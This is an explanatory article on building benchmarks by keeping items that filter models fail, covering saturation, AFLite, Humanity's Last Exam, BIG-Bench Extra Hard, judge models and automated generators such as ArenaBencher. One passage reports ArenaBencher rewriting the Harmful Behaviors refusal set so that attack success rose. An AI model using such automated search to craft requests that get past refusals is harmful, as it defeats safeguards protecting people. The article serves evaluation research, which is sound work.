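# Building benchmarks from the items models fail: selecting hard questions in rounds, and overfitting to the filter and judge models

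## Why benchmark builders keep the questions that models fail

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Each item pairs a question or task with an answer key, the answer or label that determines whether a response counts as correct. Many builders now make their benchmarks harder by running current models on many candidate items and keeping the ones the models get wrong. This practice is called adversarial selection, adversarial filtering or adversarial mining. It lowers scores quickly and with little effort, but whether the resulting benchmark measures what its builders intended depends on why the models failed.

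### Saturation

Builders keep the questions that models fail mostly because scores on their older tests have little room left to rise. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. They call it stagnated when the top models are indistinguishable but score far below that level. Five models that all score 40% are as hard to rank as five that all score 95%, but a better model could still score well above 40%.

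Suppose model A answers 470 of the 500 items on a test correctly (94%) and model B answers 480 (96%). The standard error of a score s on n items is roughly √(s(1 − s)/n), and the standard error of the gap between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 1.4 percentage points here. A gap has to exceed about twice its standard error, or 2.7 points in this case, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gap between A and B is only 2 points, so we can't tell from this test which model is better.

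Akhtar and colleagues use a more cautious version of this calculation. They replace n with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. They then divide the gap between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard by its standard error and call the result R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1. If A and B were the first and fifth models, the 500-item test would score 0.91, which they label very high. They examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Keeping the test items secret made no visible difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show whether secrecy helps.

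*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses a simpler threshold, calling a benchmark saturated if the top model leads the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. This rule doesn't account for the number of items, so a 4-point lead on 10,000 items would count as saturation even though chance would be very unlikely to produce it.

Saturation, when scores approach a test's ceiling, may mean that models have mastered the task, if the test was valid. But a developer who wants to rank leading models then needs a different test, and many switch. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects on which several leading models had passed 90%. It adds that developers may also drop a test because of cost or positioning.

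### Why keeping the failures looks like a remedy

Suppose that models A and B both answer 460 of a test's 500 items correctly. Only A gets another 10 right, only B gets another 20 right, and both miss the last 10. The 460 items that both get right don't help distinguish the models. If the builder deletes them, 40 items remain, on which A scores 25% and B scores 50%. The gap grows from 2 points to 25, and the lower scores make the test look hard again.

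Deleting the easy items widens the gap in scores but adds no evidence that B is better. B still leads by 20 to 10 on the 30 items where the models differ, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. To distinguish the models more reliably, the builder has to find more hard items. With 500 of them and the same success rates, the 25-point gap would be more than eight times its standard error. Selection on failure therefore usually starts from a pool far larger than the finished benchmark, or from a supply of new items.

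The 10 items that neither model answers may be the hardest questions in the set, or they may have wrong answer keys. They made up 2% of the original test, too few to matter much, but they make up 25% of the selected test.

Instead of selecting questions that models fail, builders can commission a harder test from scratch or keep refreshing an old one, but *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) argues that the time and cost of writing and verifying tasks make it difficult to keep pace with new models. It proposes estimating ability from how models solve the items they all get right. A language model that compared pairs of these solution transcripts predicted ability on harder items with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of earlier ones. The method worked less well when a new kind of model appeared. Judges from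 late 2024 could not reliably estimate the ability of the first reasoning models of early 2025. A benchmark built from questions that models fail avoids this kind of inference because it tests models directly on harder items.

### The selection loop

Most versions of adversarial selection run through the same steps:

1. The builder gathers candidate items from an existing dataset, the web, human writers or a language model that generates questions.
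2. One or more filter models attempt each candidate. A filter model is a model whose failures decide which items stay; papers also call it the adversary or the reference model.
3. A rule turns those attempts into a decision to keep or drop the item. The items that remain are the survivors.
4. People, or another model, check that each item is answerable and that its key is correct.
5. The builder starts the next round, with stronger filter models, new candidates or both.

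In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) give the counts for one pass through steps 1 to 4, from building ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers get wrong. For the class "dragonfly" they downloaded 81,413 pictures. Their filter models were two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They dropped a picture if the filter models classified any of ten crops of it correctly, or if either model gave the right class more than 15% confidence. That left 8,925 pictures. They then limited how many pictures could show the same misclassification, which left 1,452. From these they picked 80 clear pictures by hand, about one in a thousand of those downloaded.

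The keeping rule can be much looser. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had a model classify whether a sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards a given passage, and asked people to write sentences that it would misclassify. A single wrong prediction was enough to keep a sentence, provided that human verifiers then confirmed the writer's label. For *ArenaBencher*, Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025) rank machine-written candidates by the average loss of several models and keep those with the highest loss, so an item can survive even if one of the models solves it.

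Builders also differ on when they check validity. Hendrycks and colleagues filtered first, as did Nie and colleagues, so people did not have to check most of the pool. Liu and colleagues checked first and filtered afterwards. In either order, the filter tends to keep items with wrong answer keys, which the validity check is meant to remove, because a model that answers such an item correctly is marked wrong. Filtering by model failure does not separate these items from hard ones.

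### A short history

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term adversarial filtering. Its 113,000 questions ask what happens next in a video, and easy machine-written wrong endings were replaced until the accuracy of a group of simple classifiers fell from about 60% to near chance. The language model BERT soon scored over 86%, close to the human 88%, so *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) repeated the procedure with BERT as the filter model. People scored above 95% on the new test, and the best model scored 47%. The same year, Hendrycks and colleagues applied the method to photographs in ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 images, and found that classifiers not used in the selection also did badly. Adversarial NLI, first posted in 2019 and revised in 2020, used human writers for three rounds and retrained the model after each. The first filter model scored zero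 on its own round by design. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into an open web platform that began with four language tasks and was meant to keep adding rounds. The frontier exams of 2025 applied the filter to expert knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), for example, rejected experts' questions that leading models could already answer.

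Over these years the filter models changed from small classifiers to the strongest systems available, which made the items that passed the filter harder to check. Almost anyone can confirm that a photograph shows a dragonfly, but only a few specialists in a field can verify the listed answer to a graduate-level question.

### Judge models and their three roles

Human review is slow and expensive, so builders increasingly hand part of it to a judge model, a language model prompted to evaluate text in place of a person or a fixed scoring program. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic study of this approach in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had judge models compare two answers, score a single answer, or grade an answer against a reference solution. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed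 with each other.

That figure is about preferences between chatbot answers. Building a benchmark involves other kinds of judgment, and how much damage an error does depends on the judge's role.

A verifying judge decides whether an item and its answer key are valid. ArenaBencher uses one to admit candidates before the other models attempt them. The judge's mistakes affect every model later tested on the benchmark. It may pass an item with a wrong key, or reject a sound item because it cannot solve the problem itself. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports 98% precision for such a judge on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Nearly every question the judge flagged as invalid was invalid, but precision does not measure how many invalid questions it missed. GSM8K is also saturated, so the judge was checking problems that strong models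 can solve. A judge no stronger than the filter models lacks that advantage on items kept because those models failed them.

A grading judge decides whether a response to an item is correct or acceptable. Phan and colleagues, for example, used OpenAI's o3-mini to match responses to their answer keys. *CompassVerifier* (2025) calls this objective judgment, in contrast to subjective judgment, where no key exists and the judge rates qualities such as usefulness. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve an elementary maths problem by itself and still misjudge answers to it, because those answers misled it. In 20 trials on maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the default prompt and 3 times when it had a reference solution. The sample is tiny and the model is from 2023, but the result shows how much a judge's accuracy can depend on the information it is given.

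Grading errors do more lasting harm during selection than after a benchmark is finished, when the builder can repair them by grading the responses again. If the judge marks a filter model's correct response as wrong during selection, the item counts as one the model failed and is kept.

Other benchmarks measure the judge's own ability. *JudgeBench* (2024) is an early example, and *RankJudge* (2026) compares 21 leading judges on conversations generated for the test. These benchmarks are meant to record the judge's mistakes, and their weak point is the labels. If another model supplied the labels, the judge being tested is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with that model, even when the judge is right.

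Other papers make similar distinctions under different names. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) separates models that evaluate other models' outputs from models that annotate other text, and treats as a separate question whether a paper's main contribution is to evaluate the judge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) draws on an earlier survey that divides the uses of LLM judges into performance evaluation, data construction and model enhancement. The roles are easy to confuse because a builder can give several of them to the same model. One model may verify an item, grade the filter models' attempts at it and grade every later response.

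### What a low score on the survivors can mean

Suppose a new model correctly answers 10% of the questions that survive filtering. The score may be low because the questions are hard in the way the builder intended, and a competent expert would confirm both the answer keys and the difficulty. The questions may also be hard only for the filter models and closely related models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) warn in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* that, in the extreme, selection can fit a dataset so closely to one model's failures that it no longer measures the intended ability. Some answer keys may be wrong, so the model loses marks for correct answers. Or the judge may have admitted broken questions or rejected good responses.

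A single benchmark can contain all of these, and the people who build or rely on it can't tell from the overall score how much each contributes to a low result.

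## Selecting hard items from a pool or from human writers

Some builders start from thousands of finished items and discard the easy ones automatically. Others ask experts to write new questions and reject the ones models can answer, or redesign a whole task by hand until models do badly on it. In every case the builder has to decide which models act as the filter, how many times they attempt each item and how badly they must do for it to be kept.

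### Filtering a fixed pool with AFLite

AFLite (Lightweight Adversarial Filtering) is an algorithm that removes items a model could answer from superficial patterns. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to build a test of commonsense reasoning. Each WinoGrande question is a sentence with a blank and two possible answers. Crowd workers wrote the questions in pairs that differ by a word or two but have different right answers. Writers tend to repeat patterns without noticing, and a model can learn those patterns instead of the reasoning.

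The method behind SWAG required new machine-written text and a retrained model in every round. AFLite only deletes items and trains only small classifiers, so it is cheaper and works on datasets that nobody can extend automatically. It runs as follows:

1. The builder trains a language model on a small part of the dataset and then discards that part. For every remaining item, the builder records the model's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
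2. The program splits the items at random into a training set of fixed size and a test set. It trains a linear classifier, which predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, and applies it to the test set. It repeats this with many random splits.
3. Each item receives a predictability score, the share of correct predictions among all those made while the item was in the test set.
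4. The program deletes the items with the highest scores, up to a maximum of k, but only those that score at least a threshold τ.
5. It returns to step 2 with the remaining items. It stops when a round deletes fewer than k items or when the dataset reaches a minimum size.

This example uses a pool of six invented items, training sets of three, eight random splits per round, k = 2 and τ = 0.75. The last two columns give the correct predictions for each item.

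| Item | Answer | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Priya praised the soup but sent back the fish because the ___ was delicious. | soup | 4 of 4 | deleted |
| B. Marek adored the cabin but loathed the hotel because the ___ was filthy. | hotel | 4 of 4 | deleted |
| C. Lena enjoyed the play but walked out of the film because the ___ was dull. | film | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| D. The ladder stuck out of the van because the ___ was too long. | ladder | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
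| E. The ladder stuck out of the van because the ___ was too short. | van | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| F. Omar lent Luis a coat because ___ had forgotten to bring one. | Luis | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 |

Items A, B and C share a shortcut. A pleasant last word goes with the thing the person liked, and an unpleasant one with the thing they disliked. A classifier trained on two of these items can often predict the third. A and B score 1.0, so the program deletes them. C scores 0.75, which also meets the threshold, but the program can delete only two items per round (k = 2). In round 2, each classifier trains on three of the four remaining items, and C's score falls to 0.5. No item reaches the threshold, so the program stops.

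C survives even though it contains the same shortcut as A and B, because too few examples of the shortcut remain in the pool for a classifier to learn it. A predictability score therefore depends on the rest of the pool as well as on the item. A large model that learned the shortcut elsewhere could still use it on C.

Sakaguchi and colleagues began with 53,000 questions that human checkers had approved. They used 6,000 to train the language model RoBERTa, which supplied the embeddings, and ran AFLite on the other 47,000. In each round, AFLite trained 64 classifiers on 10,000 questions each and deleted at most 500 questions that scored 0.75 or more. After more than 60 rounds, 12,282 questions remained. About a third of these were unpaired, because AFLite can delete one question of a pair and keep the other.

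Some of the deleted questions contained the kind of shortcut in items A to C. The researchers also measured how much the embeddings of questions with one answer differed from those with the other, using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two groups have the same distribution. AFLite reduced it from 2.53 to 0.12. Deleting questions at random reduced it only to 2.51, and a filter based on associations between single words and answers reduced it to 2.42. AFLite was therefore finding patterns that a search for suspicious words would have missed.

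Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, explain what the deletions are meant to achieve. They define the representation bias of a dataset S as the accuracy that classifiers can be expected to reach on items they did not train on. Ideally, a builder would find the subset of at least n items with the lowest bias, but there are far too many subsets to check. With random splits of a fixed size, however, the bias is simply the average of the expected predictability scores s(i):

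R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ s(i), summed over the items i in S.

Deleting the highest-scoring items lowers this average. The scores of the other items then change, as C's did, so the program has to recompute them.

Repeated filtering made a clear difference when Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original dataset and 62.6% when they trained and tested it on the filtered version. It scored 72.1% when a single model filtered the dataset in one pass and kept the same number of items. The smaller training set explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% on the original test set after training on a random sample of that size.

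Human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may delete genuinely easy items along with those that contain shortcuts. Their better evidence about shortcuts comes from HANS, a separate test designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words. On one part of HANS, a model trained on a more lightly filtered third of SNLI scored 46.3%, compared with 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 19.6% after training on a random third. Differences on several other tests were small.

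AFLite normally filters training and test items together. A builder who only needs a harder test can instead train AFLite's classifiers on the training items alone and use their scores to choose which test items to delete, as Phang and colleagues did.

Current language models can attempt most questions without task-specific training, so many builders now skip the classifiers and run the models directly. *KMMMU*, a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, began with 68,214 questions. *KMMMU* (2026) ran four models in sequence, from the small Phi-3.5-Vision to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and deleted the questions each one answered correctly, which left 3,466, or about 5%. Running the models in sequence saves money because the later ones attempt fewer questions. The order doesn't affect which questions remain, apart from random variation between attempts.

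This direct filter selects for something different than AFLite does. It removes questions that a model answers correctly through sound reasoning as well as those it answers through a shortcut. The remaining questions are harder for those four models, but the filter doesn't show the builder why.

### A gate for human writers: Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues wanted closed-ended academic questions at the edge of expert knowledge. They had no existing pool to filter, so they invited specialists to write the questions and tested each one on models before accepting it. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions each supplied a question, an answer and a detailed solution.

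The filter models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all released in 2024. The filter also used o1-mini and o1-preview on questions without an image. GPT-4o was also the grading judge. A question that required an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong.

Multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam, needed a more lenient rule because a model may guess correctly. Phan and colleagues say in the main text that the models had to do worse on average than random guessing, but in an appendix they say that all but one of the models had to fail. Random guessing on a five-option question gives 20%. If the question has no image, six models answer it, so one correct response is 17% and the question passes under both versions of the rule. If it has an image, only four models answer it, so one correct response is 25% and the question passes only under the appendix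 version.

The selection rule had to allow for lucky guesses. If six models guessed independently on a five-option question, all six would be wrong only about 26% of the time, while at most one would be right about 66% of the time. Requiring every model to fail would therefore have rejected most of the multiple-choice questions that the models could only guess at.

Phan and colleagues also encouraged contributors to rework questions that a model had answered correctly through faulty reasoning, by changing details such as the number of options. The system logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went to expert review. The public exam contains 2,500 questions, and the organisers kept a further set private.

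The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The organisers awarded the prizes for quality, so a writer gained nothing extra by finding a trick that made more models fail. But only questions that passed the filter could compete, so a writer whose question was too easy had a strong reason to keep altering it until the models failed.

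The review had to catch questions that models failed but that didn't test advanced knowledge, a problem described in the reviewers' instructions. In the first round, reviewers with graduate degrees scored each question from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements. They looked for precise questions with one objectively correct answer, and rejected requests for proofs, questions about ethics and anything a web search would answer. They also had to confirm that the models had been wrong, because the automatic comparison sometimes rejected correct answers.

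In the second round, organisers and selected reviewers scored questions from 0 to 6 to choose the final set. The scale had a category for easy questions that models got wrong. It also covered artificial difficulty, such as a long calculation that would be trivial with a calculator, which the models did not have.

Reviewers checked the answers much less thoroughly. They were expected to spend three to five minutes on each question and did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five. For many questions, the main evidence that the answer was right was the contributor's own solution, and the organisers relied on audits and public error reports to find mistakes.

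The instructions also set graduate level as the usual standard for questions, but one below that level could be acceptable if the models failed it. Some questions are therefore in the exam because models of 2024 got them wrong, and a low score on those questions does not necessarily reflect a lack of advanced knowledge.

When Phan and colleagues tested the filter models on the finished exam, GPT-4o still answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and o1 answered 8.0%. The researchers attribute this to lucky guesses and to randomness in model output, which can lead a model to answer a question wrong on one attempt and right on the next. They chose to keep those questions rather than delete them and retest until the scores reached zero.

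This was a sensible choice. Suppose o1 has a one-in-ten chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. If it tried them all a second time and the ones it got right were removed, about 10 would go, and those 10 would be no easier for o1 than the 90 that remained. Its score would fall without the exam becoming harder. Phan and colleagues also warn readers not to treat small changes in scores near zero as evidence of progress.

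### Hardening whole tasks: BIG-Bench Extra Hard

A builder can also change the kind of question in a benchmark. Leading models had scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, a widely used set of 23 reasoning tasks. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced each task with a harder one that tests similar skills. For example, sorting words alphabetically became sorting them in an alphabet with two letters swapped.

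Their filter consisted of two reference models from Google. Gemini 1.5 Flash represented general-purpose models, and an experimental Gemini Thinking model represented models trained to reason at length. The researchers chose them partly for their speed, which made it practical to test many versions of a task. They tested both models on each version. If either model reached 70% accuracy, they added another source of difficulty or replaced the task, and repeated the test until both models scored below 70%.

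They also removed weaknesses in the old tasks. Eight of the 23 had only two possible answers, so random guessing scored well. In a task about identifying shapes from drawing commands, three line commands always meant a triangle, so a model could answer by counting commands instead of working out the shape. The new problems are about six times as long on average, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses to them were about seven times as long.

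The Boolean expressions task was unexpectedly difficult to make harder. The original asked models to evaluate expressions such as "(not True) or False". Kazemi and colleagues first made the expressions much longer, but the reference model's accuracy stayed high however many clauses they added. When they read its responses, they found that the model was evaluating each expression directly as a line of Python code. They then replaced some of the True and False values with sentences that were true or false, such as a statement that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, so that a model could no longer copy the expression into Python unchanged.

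The researchers had to read the model's work to find out why longer expressions were still easy, because the score alone would not have shown this. Their solution also changed what the task measures. A model now needs some factual knowledge as well as logic, so a wrong answer could come from a lack of either.

Kazemi and colleagues use the same episode to illustrate how a task's difficulty can depend on the reference model. If theirs had not used Python, they might have stopped at the longer expressions, and the task would have been too easy for any model that did use it. They tried to reduce this dependence by using strong reference models and, in most cases, looking only at their accuracy. They also caution that comparing the reference models with others on this benchmark may be unfair, and expect this problem to disappear as newer versions replace the reference models.

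Because the 70% limit applies to a whole task, individual questions that both models answer correctly can stay. A single wrong answer key is therefore no more likely to enter the benchmark than without the filter. But a fault that affects a whole task, such as unclear instructions, would lower both models' accuracy and help the task pass.

A whole-task limit is also easier to measure. Most of the finished tasks have 200 questions, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. One attempt at a single question shows only whether the model happened to be right that time.

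### Requiring every model to fail

The strictest rule keeps an item only if every filter model fails it on every attempt. The team behind MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematics, used this rule in August 2025 to build Apex, a set of competition problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes the procedure. The team searched that year's competitions by hand for problems that looked too hard for current models, and rewrote some proof problems to have a final answer. Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 then attempted each problem four times. Problems went into Apex if all 16 attempts failed, or into a companion set, the Apex Shortlist, if only some did.

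Only 12 problems qualified for Apex, compared with 48 for the Shortlist. Each Apex problem is worth more than 8 percentage points, so the set can show that models have improved but is little help in telling which of two similar models is better. Four leading models had failed all 12 Apex problems on every attempt. Within nine months, by May 2026, the best score was 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist.

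The rule also makes validation more important, because faulty problems pass it as easily as very hard ones. The MathArena team therefore checked the selected problems extensively by hand. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, likewise treats any question that all its filter models miss as possibly invalid and in need of manual review.

### Choosing the settings

The threshold strongly affects how much of the pool remains. ARCH-B generated 2,200 candidate questions and ran four models on them. All four failed on 147 questions, exactly one succeeded on 256, and exactly two succeeded on 610. Requiring every model to fail would have kept 7% of the pool, and allowing one success would have kept 18%. ARCH-B allowed up to two, which kept 1,013 questions (46%) for manual review. That is almost seven times as many as the strictest rule would have kept, but two of the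 four models could already answer most of them.

A builder can keep the questions that prove too easy for the hard set. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find and use information in a collection of documents. Its builders first removed questions that models could answer from memory, which left 246. They then ran two agents on these and labeled the 113 that both answered correctly "Easy". Those stayed in the full benchmark, and the other 133 formed the Pro version. Anyone using the benchmark can therefore see how a model does on both sets.

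The number of attempts matters because model output varies. If a model has probability p of answering an item correctly on each independent attempt, it fails all n attempts, and the item stays in the set, with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how quickly increasing n separates moderately hard items from very hard ones.

| Chance of a correct answer per attempt | Survives 1 attempt | Survives 4 attempts | Survives 16 attempts |
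|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 95% | 81% | 44% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After a single attempt, many of the surviving items are ones the model often gets right but happened to miss. Sixteen attempts remove nearly all of these, but also raise the proportion of items that no model can get right, including those with wrong answer keys. Attempts by the same model or similar models tend to fail on the same items, so extra attempts remove fewer items than the table suggests.

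Averaging several attempts limits the effect of one unusually good response without requiring models to fail completely. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, has a checklist of facts that a good response should contain. It tested questions on two models from different families and accepted a question if the responses, averaged over five passes, covered no more than 60% of the checklist.

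Using more filter models makes it less likely that an item is kept only because one model has an unusual weakness. A stronger model does not fully replace a weaker one. *DRBENCHER* (2026), which presents a program that generates research questions for AI agents, compared the questions kept by two filters. Of the questions that gpt-oss-120b failed, a weaker Llama model also failed 78.8%, so it correctly answered about a fifth of them. The paper describes the choice of filter as a setting that controls difficulty. These figures suggest that it also affects which questions a benchmark contains, even if some of the differences came from chance.

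Weak filters can still be useful. When Le Bras and colleagues ran AFLite with embeddings from an older and much weaker model, RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell by 13.7 points, compared with 30 points when the embeddings came from RoBERTa itself. A weaker filter removes less, but it takes little compute and avoids using the strongest models to select items.

Keeping the filter models separate from the models under comparison also makes the comparison fairer. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, did this for a set of 2,104 factual questions. They kept only questions that none of five open-weight models had answered correctly, then used them to compare proprietary models. The separation was incomplete, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was on the leaderboard, had used web search to produce the provisional answers for marking the five filter models. Three people later checked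 every question and answer, and could correct or reject them.

The builder must also decide who sees the filter models' responses. AFLite gives writers no feedback. The WinoGrande questions were written before the filtering began, so their writers could not adapt to the classifiers. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam could revise a question after the models answered it, and the designers of BIG-Bench Extra Hard sometimes studied how a model had solved a task. This feedback helps people find shortcuts, as it did with the Boolean expressions, and saves effort on questions that are far too easy. People also learn from it what those particular models are bad at, and may write more questions around the same weakness.

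Reviewers need a model's responses to check whether its answer was correct and whether its reasoning shows that the question is ambiguous. A builder can show reviewers the full responses and tell writers only whether the question passed. Writers then have less to adapt to, although a writer with unlimited submissions can still learn a good deal from a series of passes and failures.

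## Generating harder items in rounds with a judge model in the loop

Filtering can only find hard items that someone has already written, and expert writers are slow and expensive. A language model can write new items in seconds, so some builders automate the whole loop. One model writes candidate items, a judge model admits those it rates valid, and the builder keeps the ones that other models fail. The builder can then give the kept items to the generating model and prompt it for more like them.

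ArenaBencher, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2025, uses this method to refresh benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into models' training data. It replaces every item with a new one meant to test the same ability and be harder.

### How ArenaBencher rewrites an item

The program starts with an existing benchmark and a pool of K models. It handles each original item separately:

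1. A language model describes the ability that the item tests. For a maths problem, the description covers the operations required and what makes the problem challenging.
2. A generator model receives the item and the description and writes n new questions with answers.
3. A verifying judge labels each candidate valid or invalid, and the program drops the invalid ones.
4. The program draws m models at random from the pool, where m is √K rounded up. It favours models it has used less often, so that all of them have about the same influence.
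5. It scores each remaining candidate x by the average loss of those m models, L(x) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(M, x). The loss ℓ(M, x) is high when model M gives the listed answer a low probability.
6. It keeps the k candidates with the highest average loss.
7. It adds these to the generator's prompt as examples and returns to step 2. After R rounds, the highest-scoring candidate from the last round replaces the original item.

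Liu and colleagues used six models, three of which scored each set of candidates. They ran three rounds with five candidates each and kept the top three as examples, so the program considered at most 15 candidates per original item. GPT-4o did all the language work in steps 1 to 3. The judge is the same model that wrote the candidates, although the paper describes it as independent. If the judge accepts a faulty item, that item can become an example for the next round.

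The generator's prompt calls for questions of similar difficulty to the original, not harder ones, and instructs the model to learn from the examples. Any increase in difficulty must therefore come from the selection in step 6 and from what the generator learns from the surviving questions.

The paper is inconsistent about where the final answer key comes from. One formula pairs the new question with the original answer, but the pseudocode keeps the new answer, and the prompt for maths problems requires the generator to write a full new solution. If the pseudocode is right, GPT-4o wrote the answer keys and was also the only routine check on them.

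The researchers average the loss over several models so that the program favours weaknesses the models share, but averaging doesn't guarantee this. Suppose three models give the listed answer to candidate X probabilities of 90%, 90% and 0.25%, and all three give the answer to candidate Y a probability of 13.5%. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, X's losses are about 0.1, 0.1 and 6, which average 2.07, and Y's losses are all about 2. The program ranks X above Y, although two of the three models do well on X.

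### ArenaBencher's four measures

Liu and colleagues evaluate the new benchmark with four measures. Here acc(k) is the accuracy of model k, N is the number of items and c(k) is the number of items that model k fails.

- Difficulty = 1 − the highest acc(k) in the pool. This is the error rate of the best model.
- Separability = (1/K) Σ |acc(k) − average accuracy|. It is high when the models' scores are far apart.
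- Fairness = 1 − (1/K) Σ |c(k) − average c| / N. It is high when the models fail about equally often.
- Alignment = the share of new items that a judge model labels as testing the original ability.

Fairness always equals 1 − separability, so a benchmark can't improve on both. This is because a model that fails c(k) of N items has an accuracy of 1 − c(k)/N, which makes its distance from the average the same whether one counts failures or successes. Fairness also doesn't show that models share weaknesses, since two models can fail the same number of items without failing any of the same ones.

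The researchers applied the method to GSM8K, to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and to Harmful Behaviors, a set of requests that a model should refuse. For Harmful Behaviors they report the attack success rate, the share of requests that produce a harmful response, so higher is worse. The table gives results for the default version with three scoring models. The first row averages the six models' individual scores.

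| Original → new, % | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | Harmful Behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy or attack success rate | 71.2 → 37.9 | 56.3 → 32.7 | 35.5 → 50.5 |
| Difficulty | 9.9 → 41.4 | 31.4 → 47.0 | 5.2 → 24.2 |
| Separability | 15.2 → 12.2 | 8.5 → 7.2 | 17.1 → 14.5 |
| Fairness | 84.8 → 87.8 | 91.4 → 92.8 | 82.9 → 85.5 |
| Alignment (new items only) | 91.3 | 91.4 | 90.6 |

All three sets became much harder for these models. According to the abstract, the method also improves separability, but with three scoring models, separability fell on every set. With one scoring model, it rose slightly on CommonsenseQA and Harmful Behaviors and fell on GSM8K.

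The new items also changed which model came first. On the original CommonsenseQA, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B led with 68.6% and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B scored 65.1%. On the new version, Llama scored 53.0% and Qwen 33.9%. Scores from the same six models can't show whether the original questions missed a weakness in Qwen or the rewriting accidentally favoured Llama.

### Held-out models and human checks

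Liu and colleagues tested only the six models that took turns selecting the items, and they define difficulty as the error rate of the best of the six. A high difficulty score is therefore partly a result of the program searching for items these models would fail.

The version with one scoring model offers some indirect evidence that the items are hard for other models too. If the draws were even, each model made the final choice for about one item in six. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 90.1% on the original GSM8K. Had it kept that accuracy on the items other models chose, its score could have fallen by at most about 15 points, but it fell by 26. At least some of the fall must have come from items it didn't choose in the last round. This doesn't show that selection was the cause, because the researchers did not compare the selected items with rewritten items picked at random. GPT-4o's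 rewriting alone may have made the questions harder or less clear.

Three annotators with mathematical expertise checked 100 of the new GSM8K items. They judged 95 to be aligned with the original purpose and 96 to be correct and solvable. With a sample of this size, the true share of faulty items could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The researchers describe no similar check for the other two datasets.

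They describe one failure in detail, in which the judge accepted a new problem that had no answer. The original problem involved distances in a fantasy story and required multiplication and subtraction. The description of the ability was accurate, but the new problem left out a time limit needed to solve it. It also required division, which the original did not.

### Searching for hard topics: AutoBencher

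*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) searches for hard topics instead of hard questions. In each of eight rounds, GPT-4 Turbo proposes five topics within a broad subject such as history. The program discards obscure topics, which for most subjects means those whose Wikipedia article has fewer than 500,000 views. GPT-4 Turbo then writes 50 questions on each remaining topic, and a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers them. The program adds each topic and the weaker model's accuracy on it to the next round's prompt, to show GPT-4 Turbo which kinds of topic were difficult.

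After the last round, the program tests 17 models on the proposed topics and picks the topic with the highest value of

J = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability.

ArenaBencher's definitions of difficulty and separability come from here. The weight of 10 puts the three terms on a similar scale. To measure novelty, the program uses linear regression to predict each model's accuracy on the topic from its scores on existing benchmarks. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' predicted and actual rankings. A topic scores high on novelty if a usually strong model does badly on it. For example, Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average on existing economics tests but sixteenth on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

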